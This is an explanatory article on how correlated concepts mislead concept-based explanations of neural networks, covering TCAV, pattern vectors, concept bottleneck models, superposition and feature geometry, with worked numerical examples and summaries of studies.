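# Correlated concepts in neural networks: how they mislead concept-based explanations and how they can be separated

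## What concept-based explanations are and how correlations enter them

A concept-based explanation describes the behaviour of a neural network through properties that people can name in an input, such as "striped", "has a beard" or "past tense". The numbers computed inside a network have no such names. An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it, and the last layer outputs a score for each possible answer. A layer's activations for one input are the representation of that input at that layer. A representation often holds hundreds or thousands of numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

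*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). It divides a network into a part that computes the representation and a part that computes the answer from that representation. A concept-based explanation has to connect the concept to the representation, to the answer, or to both.

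*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a network that classifies photographs by scene. The network classifies one photograph as "bedroom", and the explanation is a weighted sum of 37 visual concepts, beginning with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for sofa. The presence of a concept counts towards "bedroom" if its weight is positive and against it if negative. The weight on bed is unsurprising. The weight on sky is odder, and may come from bedrooms photographed with a window in view. The weights come from a regression that predicts the network's outputs from concept labels without using its internal representation, so a concept can get a weight merely because it tends to occur with something else the network responds to.

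### Three families of methods

Concept vectors and probes start from a trained network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. They run both through the network and train a linear classifier (a probe) to tell the two groups apart by their activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Their TCAV score is the fraction of images of a class for which a tiny step along that vector raises the class score. A TCAV score near 1 for "striped" on zebra photographs means that, for almost every photograph, a tiny step in the striped direction raises the "zebra" score. Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from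 0.5. This test filters out meaningless vectors, but it doesn't detect a vector that mixes two concepts in the same proportion every time.

Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one on knee X-rays. It first predicts ten clinical ratings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the severity of arthritis from those ten numbers alone. The predicted ratings serve as the explanation, and a radiologist can overwrite one to see how the predicted severity changes. Both uses depend on the bone spur rating actually measuring bone spurs. Koh and colleagues check this by measuring accuracy on held-out images, but acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still be highly accurate if those images are skewed.

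A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without concept labels. Its encoder computes how much of each direction is present in a representation, and its decoder adds up the few that are present, in those amounts, to reconstruct the representation. People then name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Concept frustration* (2026) treats such a dictionary and a bottleneck model as two routes from the same activations to a prediction. The bottleneck model uses concepts labeled in the data, whereas a person still has to interpret the dictionary's concepts.

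### An example with 100 images

We might label 100 images for two concepts, A and B. For each image, a = +1 if the image shows A and a = −1 if it does not, and b is defined the same way for B.

| Images | a | b | Representation z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +1 | +1 | u + v |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | u − v |
| 10 | −1 | +1 | −u + v |
| 40 | −1 | −1 | −u − v |

Half the images show A and half show B, so each label has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Pearson correlation is therefore the average of the product ab, which is +1 in 80 images and −1 in 20, giving (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6.

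The last column comes from an idealised network whose representation is z = a·u + b·v, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. The dot product of z with each concept's direction recovers that concept's value exactly, so z·u = a and z·v = b in all 100 images. Each concept has its own separate direction even though the labels are strongly correlated.

Much of the confusion in this field comes from three words that writers use almost interchangeably. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, for instance, take a cosine similarity near zero between two concept vectors to suggest "orthogonality and independence". The words mean different things:

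- **Orthogonal** describes two directions at right angles, whose cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths) is zero. In the 100 images u and v are orthogonal, but the scores z·u and z·v correlate at 0.6.
- **Uncorrelated** describes two quantities whose covariance over a dataset is zero. Code a head turned left, straight or right as −1, 0 and +1, equally often, and code a hidden ear as 1 for either turn and 0 otherwise: left and right cancel and the covariance is zero, but the pose settles whether an ear is out of sight.
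- **Independent** describes two quantities when knowing one tells nothing about the other. Spread the 100 images evenly, 25 to each row of the table, and a and b are independent, but a network could still encode them along directions 60 degrees apart, which are not orthogonal.

If two labels each take only two values, they are independent whenever they are uncorrelated. Graded scores, which most explanation methods produce, can be uncorrelated but still dependent. The term "orthogonal" can also cause confusion because it applies to lists of scores, with one entry per image. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) extracts latent variables whose score lists are orthogonal in this sense. Because the scores average zero, these variables are uncorrelated. The method's full name includes the word "independent", but the construction doesn't guarantee independence.

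### Where a correlation can sit

A correlation between concepts can exist in the data's labels, in the network's representation, or in the explanation method and the dataset used to fit it. Each can occur without the others, and a remedy aimed at the wrong one will not help.

Correlations between labels usually reflect the world the images come from, but annotators can strengthen or create them. Koh and colleagues also trained a bottleneck model on bird photographs with noisy attribute labels, which they cleaned by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". This removes any variation within a species that could have helped to tell two attributes apart. Correlated labels need not do any damage by themselves, as the 100 images show. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports an experiment that raised the correlation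 between pairs of known concepts in the training set step by step. Probes identified the concepts equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse after that, while one variant of the sparse autoencoder did not get worse even at 1.0. A moderate correlation in the labels is therefore a weak reason to distrust an explanation, at least with a well-chosen method. The correlation of 0.6 in the example is just above the level at which probes began to get worse.

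A representation can mix two concepts even when the labels are perfectly balanced. Suppose each row of the table still has 25 images, but the network encodes B along a direction w at 60 degrees to u, so that z = a·u + b·w. The score along u is then a + 0.5b. An image with both concepts scores 1.5 and an image with A alone scores 0.5, so the score meant to measure A also includes half of b. Projecting onto a direction at right angles to w still recovers a. If w and u coincide, a cannot be recovered, because the representation contains only the sum a + b, and an image with A alone has the same representation as an image with B alone.

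A network can represent two concepts in nearly the same way when nothing in its training depended on telling them apart. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on three versions of a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely; in the second, only triangles could be red; in the third, red and triangle always appeared together. The cosine similarity between the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first version and was small but positive in the second. In the third, it approached the similarity between vectors for the same concept.

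Nicolson and colleagues used the version where only triangles are red to test which concepts mattered for the class "striped triangles". The class depends only on stripes and triangles, but "red" still received a high TCAV score. The network missed none of the 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, so they conclude that it probably does not use colour and that the score is misleading. Perfect accuracy does show that the network can manage without red, though red might still add a little to the class score. If the images used to fit the vectors carried the same association as the training images, red and triangles could also be mixed in the network, in the fitted vectors, or in both, and the experiment does not show which.

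Rane and colleagues tested whether correlations in the auditing data, the images on which an explanation method is run, can by themselves raise a concept's measured importance. They took a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without the dark rim of a microscope lens and inserted this artefact into the auditing images. As the rim's correlation with melanoma in those images rose, the share of importance that a linear probe assigned to it also rose, to as much as 12%. The network's weights stayed fixed, so the increase can only have come from the auditing data.

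The 100 images can also illustrate this mechanism. Suppose the labels are balanced again and u and v are orthogonal, so that A and B are neither correlated in the images nor entangled in the network. An analyst collects examples of A that all happen to show B, and counterexamples that show neither. The two groups sit at u + v and −u − v, so the only direction that separates them is u + v, which has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with both u and v. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties in the example pictures.

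Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of dataset can change an explanation by explaining one scene classifier with two standard collections of labelled images. The explanation for the answer "hockey arena" used the concepts grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names. Concept vectors for the same 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 between the collections, although most of the concepts were easy to detect using either. Correlated concepts are only one possible cause of these differences. The collections also differ in how often a concept appears (dogs are in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other), and the comparison does not separate the causes. *ConceptSMILE*, a 2026 framework for auditing such explanations, lists the choice of layer as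 another factor that can change the explanation of an unchanged model, and treats entanglement, spurious correlation and leakage as separate faults.

A method can mix concepts even when the dataset is unbiased. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions u + v and u − v instead of u and v. Then z = ½(a + b)·(u + v) + ½(a − b)·(u − v), which reproduces every representation in the table without error. Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in a network's reconstructed predictions is at most the reconstruction error times a constant, so this dictionary also reproduces the predictions exactly. Yet neither of its directions represents A or B alone. A guarantee like this applies to the concepts taken together and doesn't show that each one is correctly named.

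### Spurious and grounded correlations

Suppose a photographer whose camera prints a timestamp in the corner works mostly with blond people. Timestamp and hair colour then correlate in the pictures, but the link breaks when someone else takes the photographs. Beards and moustaches correlate for biological reasons, so that link will appear in almost any collection of portraits. Other correlations follow from what the words mean. Nicolson and colleagues give blue and sky as a pair that nobody should treat as independent. They also found that vectors for mutually exclusive colours often point in partly opposite directions, so that the vector for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green". Kim and colleagues noticed that vectors for brown hair and black hair are "far from orthogonal", which they call natural and expected.

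Under the textbook definition, given in the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a correlation is spurious if it is coincidental or if an outside variable produces it. Read strictly, this makes beard and moustache a spurious pair, because neither causes the other and both depend on male sex. A more useful test is whether the correlation follows from the meaning or the causes of the concepts, and so would hold in other datasets. Some pairs fall in between. For example, beards and neckties go together in photographs of celebrities because of how men dress on certain occasions, so the correlation holds only where men follow that custom.

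Even when a correlation is grounded, whether it belongs in an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers use the word "spurious" and found that they judge a correlation largely by its effect on the model's behaviour, on task performance, or on a wider goal such as fairness. They call deciding whether a correlation is desirable a "situated judgment". *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), on a severe form of lung failure, reports that correcting related clinical concepts together repaired more wrong diagnoses than correcting them as if they were independent. Removing the correlations there would discard useful medical knowledge. Koh and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which swelling does not cause arthritis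 but predicts it well enough to be worth including in the model. But a radiologist who wants to know whether the network detected a bone spur in an X-ray or inferred it from the narrowed joint beside it needs a bone spur score that the joint space does not affect, even if the medical link between the two is sound.

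## Words that occur together: how data shapes the directions of features

The network in the 100-image example had two dimensions for two concepts, so each concept could have its own direction however strongly the labels correlated. Networks trained on real data rarely have a dimension for every concept. The language model Llama 3 8B uses representations of 4,096 numbers to score more than 128,000 vocabulary items, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, so most items' directions have to overlap with others. Experiments on small networks suggest that which features' directions overlap depends largely on which features occur together in the training data.

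In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that a network represents along a direction. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal, and the network can still recover the features approximately. In the experiments below, the features are known in advance and most are single words, so each is also a concept that people can name.

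### The earlier account: overlap as noise

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and rebuild the list. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Each network gives feature i a direction wᵢ and adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's value. To rebuild feature i, it takes the dot product of that sum with wᵢ, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative result with zero.

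How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network gave the two most important features orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

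Elhage and colleagues explain these shapes as a trade-off. Storing one more feature lowers the error on that feature, but when the feature is active, it also shifts the reconstructed value of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. They call this shift interference. It is negative when two features point in opposite directions, and the ReLU removes it as long as only one of them is active. On this account, interference is noise, and a good arrangement keeps it small or negative.

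They also tried correlated features, making all members of a group active or inactive together. When the network had enough room, it gave the members of a group orthogonal directions. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with less still, it merged two features into a single direction representing their sum. *The Persian Rug* (2024), which solves a toy model of this kind mathematically, left correlated data as an open question.

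### Ten thousand words in a few hundred dimensions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the synthetic features with words from real text. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, dropped very common words such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. They then turned every block of 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) into a bag of words, a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that shows which words appear in the block, but not their order or how often they occur. This gave about 1.6 million lists for training and 180,000 for validation. The network is an autoencoder with the same design as the one Elhage and colleagues used, and is trained to rebuild each list from a much shorter one of, say, 200 or 800 numbers.

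Let fⱼ be 1 if word j is in the block and 0 if it is not. The representation is the sum of fⱼwⱼ over all words, so its dot product with wᵢ is the sum of fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ). Separating word i from the other words gives its rebuilt value:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal, which comes from word i itself. The sum is the interference from all the other words in the block, and bᵢ is the bias. If the other words occur independently of word i, the interference is unrelated to whether word i is present and only adds error. If they tend to occur with word i, the interference tends to be high when the rebuilt value should be high, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference.

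Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6 and a dot product of 0.4 with the direction for "December", and the bias is −0.4.

| Words in the block | Signal | Interference | Bias | Rebuilt value for "Christmas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas, December | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Christmas | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| December | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

"December" raises the value for "Christmas" from 0.2 towards the correct answer of 1, and the bias prevents a false positive when "December" occurs without "Christmas". The numbers in the table are invented, but in the trained network the value for "Christmas" on its own was also 0.2, and the other words in the block brought the value closer to 1 in 81% of the validation blocks that contained "Christmas". A block that names all twelve months doesn't cause a false positive either, because the months' contributions nearly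 cancel out.

Interference does no harm when two words always occur together. Suppose the network has one dimension for both. It can give each word a weight of about 0.71, so that both squared lengths and the dot product are 0.5. Each word then comes out at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 when the words are present and at 0 when they are absent, without a ReLU or a bias. Prieto and colleagues show that the best linear autoencoder reconstructs any number of words exactly, as long as the data vary along no more directions than the network has dimensions. If each feature is measured from its average, the interference on word i is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is exactly the part of the value that the signal leaves out.

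Real text only comes close to this condition. A few themes account for much of the variation in which words appear together, and the rest produces errors that the ReLU and the bias still have to suppress.

The two ways of handling interference also differ in the size of the weights they need. If the network filters interference out, each feature needs a squared length of about 1 to be recovered from its own signal, so the squared weights add up to about d, the number of features stored. If the network projects the data onto m shared dimensions, they add up to m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common training technique, penalises large weights and so favours the second solution, in which features overlap. A tighter bottleneck (a smaller m) widens the gap. Both solutions are idealised, and Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they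 have no complete theory of when networks learn each one.

### What the trained networks learned

Prieto and colleagues first tested the idea on twelve artificial features arranged like months. For each sample, they picked a point in the year and made features closer to that point more likely to be active. They then trained autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions. Below six dimensions, the network arranged the twelve directions in a circle, as a purely linear autoencoder does. From six to ten, it stored them as opposed pairs and relied on the ReLU. At twelve, the directions were nearly orthogonal. The switch at six makes sense because six is the fewest dimensions that can hold twelve features as opposed pairs on separate axes.

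Elhage and colleagues had already found opposed pairs, so the new work narrows the scope of their account but leaves much of it intact. They had also seen correlated features represented side by side. But their correlated features came in small groups whose members took unrelated values when active, so merging two of them always lost information. The twelve artificial months share two main dimensions of variation, and each has its own place on the circle, so a network can overlap them heavily and still keep them distinct.

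The word data gave similar results. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. They appeared in two-dimensional maps of the directions, which can exaggerate clusters, but three different mapping methods showed them. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months still lay in a circle in calendar order when plotted along their two main axes of variation. Months that are neighbors in this circle also occur together more often in the text. For example, January occurs with February and December more often than with August.

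Constructive interference does not account for most of the vocabulary, however. Prieto and colleagues checked which words a linear decoder could recover with an R² of at least 0.5 in a network with 800 dimensions. (R² is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.) Only the 522 most frequent words passed. Another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder, which leaves more than 5,000 in neither group. Recovering a word can also depend on both mechanisms. For example, "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 in real text but close to zero when the researchers presented each word alone.

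Prieto and colleagues also found that larger blocks strengthen the shared structure and increase the part of the reconstruction that a linear decoder can reproduce. In blocks of 20 records, "December" and "Christmas" count as occurring together even if several paragraphs separate them. The amount of overlap in these networks therefore depends partly on how the researchers divided the text.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

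If co-occurrence shapes the directions of features, networks trained separately on data with the same correlations should arrange those directions similarly. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a classifier that receives evidence for 90 classes, compresses it into 30 dimensions and predicts the class with the most evidence. They trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of three kinds of data. For every pair of networks, they compared the full set of cosine similarities between class directions using the Pearson coefficient.

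| Correlation in the inputs | Agreement, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Agreement, 6 classes in 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Each class paired with one other | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| All classes correlated in a cycle | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Chance largely determines which classes overlap when inputs are uncorrelated, but the data almost fully determine it when inputs are correlated in a cycle. Finding the same overlap after retraining a network is therefore not evidence that the two concepts are related in meaning, because both networks may have learned it from the same correlations.

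The effect varies more in direction than in strength. In the paired condition, classes that were active together became orthogonal, whereas related words in the bag-of-words networks moved closer together. The difference in tasks may explain this. A network that has to pick the strongest of several active classes loses accuracy when those classes overlap, but a network that has to reconstruct all of them can benefit from overlap because each active class strengthens the others. Classes also have more room to separate when each has only one partner. Correlation in the data constrains the angle between two features but does not by itself make that angle small.

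### Whether overlap is a defect

In the bag-of-words networks, overlapping directions are an efficient way to rebuild ordinary text with limited space, not a fault that better training would remove. The network has a bias and a ReLU to suppress the false alarms that overlap causes, but someone who uses the dot product with the "Christmas" direction as a Christmas score may apply neither. In the example above, a block with "December" alone then scores 0.4, and adding a second related word with the same overlap raises the score to 0.8. A block with "Christmas" alone scores only 0.6, so no threshold on that score can separate the blocks that contain "Christmas" from those that do not. The same overlap can also give fitted concept vectors a high cosine similarity, or lead a sparse autoencoder to merge two features into one latent.

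How much trouble this overlap causes depends on whether the representation also contains information specific to the feature. None of the months' directions is orthogonal to the others, but a linear decoder that accounts for the overlap can still separate the months, recovering them with an R² of 0.98. The representation contains much less information specific to "Beatles", because the network infers the word almost entirely from its context. A high "Beatles" score therefore mostly indicates that the text contains words that usually accompany "Beatles".

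Prieto and colleagues found that words the network hardly reconstructs, those with an R² below 0.3, still form meaningful clusters. In the network with 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate regions within a larger science cluster, although the network could only partly reconstruct many of them. A direction can therefore have the right neighbours while carrying little information about the word itself, which matters because people often name a direction by looking at its neighbours.

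On inputs that resemble the training data, the overlap helps the network and is a problem only for people trying to interpret it. On unusual inputs, it also causes the network to make errors. The network's value for "Christmas" is too low when the word appears in a text about something else, and may be too high when a text is full of Christmas vocabulary but never mentions the word. Deliberate attacks can exploit overlap even more directly. Stevinson and colleagues made small changes to inputs, chosen to alter a classifier's answer without changing the correct one. The classifier withstood the attack on 98.7% of inputs with two classes in two dimensions, but on only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

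### From small autoencoders to large models

The bag-of-words network has one layer of weights and ignores word order, so its results may not hold for language models. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters of related words and a circle of weekdays in a second collection, OpenWebText. When they trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, they again found clusters and a circle of months. But this transformer had to report which words had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task, whereas language models learn by predicting the next word.

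*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) first studies word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. The paper proves that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the months' positions along the main axes of their vectors follow waves over the year. The slowest wave is the strongest and takes up the first two axes as a sine and a cosine, which together place the months on a circle. Embeddings trained on English Wikipedia matched the prediction, and so did the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters.

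Karkada and colleagues also tried to remove the circle's apparent cause by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance and computing the embeddings again. The months still lay in a circle in the right order, because other words also follow the seasons. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order. Deleting the training examples that contain two concepts together may therefore fail to separate them, because a third concept related to both can keep their directions close.

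The proof covers only word embeddings, and Gemma 2 2B is a small model by current standards. Language models also adjust a word's representation to its context. In the embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and closely predicts the arrangement of chords in Bach's chorales, but it only suggests that the activations of large language models might follow the same rule.

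The best evidence on weight decay outside autoencoders comes from image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with 384 dimensions to sort pictures into ten classes. As they increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6. Classifiers trained from scratch arrived at similar arrangements of the classes, such as placing "cat" nearer to "dog". But when the training started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied at random from one run to the next. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the shared arrangement to classes that are hard for a network to tell apart, which the pretrained network no longer had.

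Finally, a circle can arise without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, and showed it each pair of numbers only once. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it computes the answer from sines and cosines. Accuracy stayed at 94% when the researchers kept only those components and fell to 3% when they removed them. A language model may need its circle of months for similar calculations, such as finding the month five months after November. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure matches what occurs together in the data, but leave separating the two origins in realistic models to future work.

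## Neckties and moustaches: concept vectors that point the same way

CelebA contains celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "wearing necktie", "mustache" and "blond hair". Erogullari and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, to detect blond hair in these photographs. They fitted a concept vector for each label in the last convolutional layer and measured the cosine similarity of every pair. "High cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" have very similar vectors. There are also two large groups of labels with similar vectors, one for attributes common in photographs of men and one for those common in photographs of women. The same two groups appear in the correlations between the labels.

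Researchers usually take high cosine similarity between two concept vectors as a sign of entanglement, but it does not show whether the network or the fitting method mixed the concepts. Separating the vectors corrects an error only if the fitting method mixed them.

### Two ways to fit a concept vector

Both common methods start from the representations z of a set of images, each with a label t that is +1 if the image shows the concept and −1 if it does not.

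In the original method, Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the label from the representation and use its weights as the concept vector h.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reverse the prediction. Their pattern method predicts the representation from the label. For each number in the representation, a least-squares fit finds how much that number changes with the label, and these slopes together form the vector:

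h = cov(z, t) / var(t)

For a label with two values, this vector points from the average representation of the images without the concept to the average of the images with it.

The two methods can give different directions because a classifier's weights depend on everything that helps or hinders separation. Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where the concept shifts the points horizontally and noise spreads them along a slanted line. The classifier's weights tilt away from the slanted line, because noise along the direction of the weights would make points with the concept harder to separate from points without it. The pattern method returns the horizontal direction, because the noise is the same on average in both groups and cancels out.

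They also compared the methods in real networks, using two versions of each image, one with a concept and one without. The concepts were a timestamp on photographs of skin, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts of synthetic birds. The change in the network's representation from one version to the other shows the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern vectors were closer to that direction than the classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the images better.

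Pahde and colleagues use the term "distractor" for anything in the representation that is unrelated to the label, including the signals of other concepts. But another concept's signal cancels out only if that concept is equally common in both groups of images. If most men in neckties also have moustaches and few people without neckties do, the difference between the two groups' averages also includes the signal for moustaches. Pahde and colleagues left correlated concepts to future work, and three of them took up the problem with Erogullari.

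### How the pattern method mixes separate concepts

The 100-image example shows the size of the error. Its representation is z = a·u + b·v, where u and v are orthogonal and the labels a and b correlate at 0.6. Both labels have a variance of 1, so the pattern method returns for A

cov(z, a) = cov(a, a)·u + cov(b, a)·v = u + 0.6v

The averages confirm this. Of the 50 images with A, 40 have the representation u + v and 10 have u − v, so their average is u + 0.6v. The images without A average to the negative of this, so the vector for A points along u + 0.6v. By the same calculation, the vector for B points along v + 0.6u. The dot product of these two expressions is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and each has a squared length of 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, so their cosine similarity is 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88.

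The network in this example keeps the concepts perfectly separate, yet the fitted vectors are only 28 degrees apart, and each is 31 degrees away from the concept it is named after. For any correlation r, the cosine between the fitted vectors is 2r/(1 + r²), so even a correlation of 0.3 gives a cosine of 0.55. Collecting more images with the same correlation does not reduce the error, which comes from the correlation rather than the sample size.

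A regression on both labels at once avoids the error. It finds the vectors h_A and h_B that bring a·h_A + b·h_B as close as possible to z across all images. In the example, only u and v reproduce all 100 representations exactly, so the regression returns them. It can separate the two concepts because 20 of the images show just one of them. The regression does not assume that the directions are orthogonal, so if the network encodes B along a direction w at 60 degrees to u, it returns u and w.

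The table compares the direction each method returns for A when the labels have a correlation of 0.6. The entries in the column with noise are averages over many samples, with random variation of variance 1 in every direction.

| Method | u and v orthogonal, no noise | u and v orthogonal, noise | B along w, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern method, one label | u + 0.6v | u + 0.6v | u + 0.6w |
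| Least-squares classifier | u | u + 0.37v | at right angles to w |
| Pattern method, both labels | u | u | u |

Without noise, the classifier can detect A perfectly without using B. With noise, B becomes useful evidence for A, so the classifier gives it some weight. When the concept directions are not orthogonal, the classifier's vector measures A without interference from B, but it is the wrong direction for inserting A. In the last column, a step along that vector adds A and removes half as much B. This fits the advice of Pahde and colleagues to use classifier weights for detecting a concept and pattern vectors when the direction itself matters.

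The joint regression has requirements that real data may not meet. Every image needs labels for both concepts, but analysts often collect a separate set of examples for each concept. Any third concept that correlates with A and affects the representation also needs a label, or part of its effect will end up in A's vector. The concepts' contributions must also be additive, as they are in the example. If the two labels always agree, no regression can separate them. A weaker correlation r still makes the estimates less stable, multiplying their variance by 1/(1 − r²), which is about 1.6 at r = 0.6 and about 50 at r = 0.99.

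CelebA has all 40 labels for every photograph, so Erogullari and colleagues could have used a joint regression, which is simpler than their repair. They compare the repair only with vectors fitted one at a time, so we can't tell from their results whether the regression would have worked as well.

### Misleading TCAV scores

TCAV tests whether a small step along a concept vector raises the class score. For each image of the class, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the representation, then takes the dot product of this gradient with the concept vector. If the dot product is positive, a small step along the vector raises the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which the dot product is positive.

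Suppose the class score in the 100-image example is z·v, which depends only on B. The gradient is then v in every image. Its dot product with A's true direction u is 0, but its dot product with the fitted vector u + 0.6v is 0.6. The TCAV score for A is therefore 1, the maximum, even though the network doesn't use A. TCAV counts only the sign of each dot product, so a correlation of 0.01 between the labels would give the same score. The error can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. If the class score is z·u − 2(z·v), A raises it, but a step along u + 0.6v changes it by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the TCAV score for A is 0.

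Pahde and colleagues tested TCAV on synthetic birds whose class depends on a single part, with the other parts chosen at random. The class-defining part should therefore receive an extreme score. Pattern vectors gave the most extreme score possible in all three networks tested, while classifier weights did so in only one. But randomly chosen parts do not correlate with one another, so the experiment did not test the pattern method on correlated concepts, where it goes wrong.

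Nicolson and colleagues tested correlated concepts in Elements, the synthetic dataset of coloured shapes described earlier. The way they built their example images may explain the misleading TCAV score of "red". Each example of "red" contains four red objects, with shapes and textures that occur in that version of the dataset. If only triangles can be red, every example shows four red triangles. A vector fitted to these examples would also encode "triangle" even if the network represented colour and shape separately, so the experiment is better evidence of a fault in the examples than of entanglement in the network.

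The same kind of mixing occurred in a network trained on ordinary photographs. The vectors closest to the one for "sidewalk" were those for bicycle, road and hedge, and many of the example pictures of hedges also showed a path or road.

Counterexamples can also mix concepts. Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for medical concepts in a melanoma classifier, including regular and irregular blood vessel structures. With random images as counterexamples, the probes were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%, but vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar. For example, the vector for regular vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels and zero or negative similarities with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because the two concepts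 had the same counterexamples.

The TCAV scores in that experiment looked medically sensible, with irregular features counting towards a malignant diagnosis, but Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of vectors supports meaningful scores. Plausible scores are weak evidence that the vectors are right, because the correlations that mix the concepts are often plausible too.

They advise checking whether the cosines between related concepts match the concepts' meanings, and keeping in mind that a high TCAV score may reflect a correlated concept. They also recommend fitting vectors in several layers. In Elements, for one class, the score for the shape "cross" was positive in one layer and negative in the next, although shape probes were more than 93% accurate in both. They also suggest checking whether a vector depends on position, since examples with stripes only on the left produce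 a vector for "stripes on the left". These checks can reveal a problem but do not correct the vectors.

### Heatmaps and added moustaches

Erogullari and colleagues use heatmaps to show the effect of mixed vectors. They take the dot product of a photograph's representation with a concept vector, then use layer-wise relevance propagation to trace this score back through the network to the pixels that raised or lowered it. The heatmap for "blond hair" highlights the hair but also marks the necktie as evidence against blond hair. The heatmap for "necktie" likewise marks the hair as evidence against a necktie.

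Blond hair and neckties rarely occur together in CelebA, so with the pattern method, the presence of one lowers the score for the other. If the labels in the 100-image example correlated at −0.6, the vector for A would be u − 0.6v, and the presence of B would lower the score for A. Erogullari and colleagues say that the model tends to use one concept as a sign that the other is absent, but the heatmaps do not show that the classifier does this, because they trace a score computed with the fitted vector, not the classifier's output.

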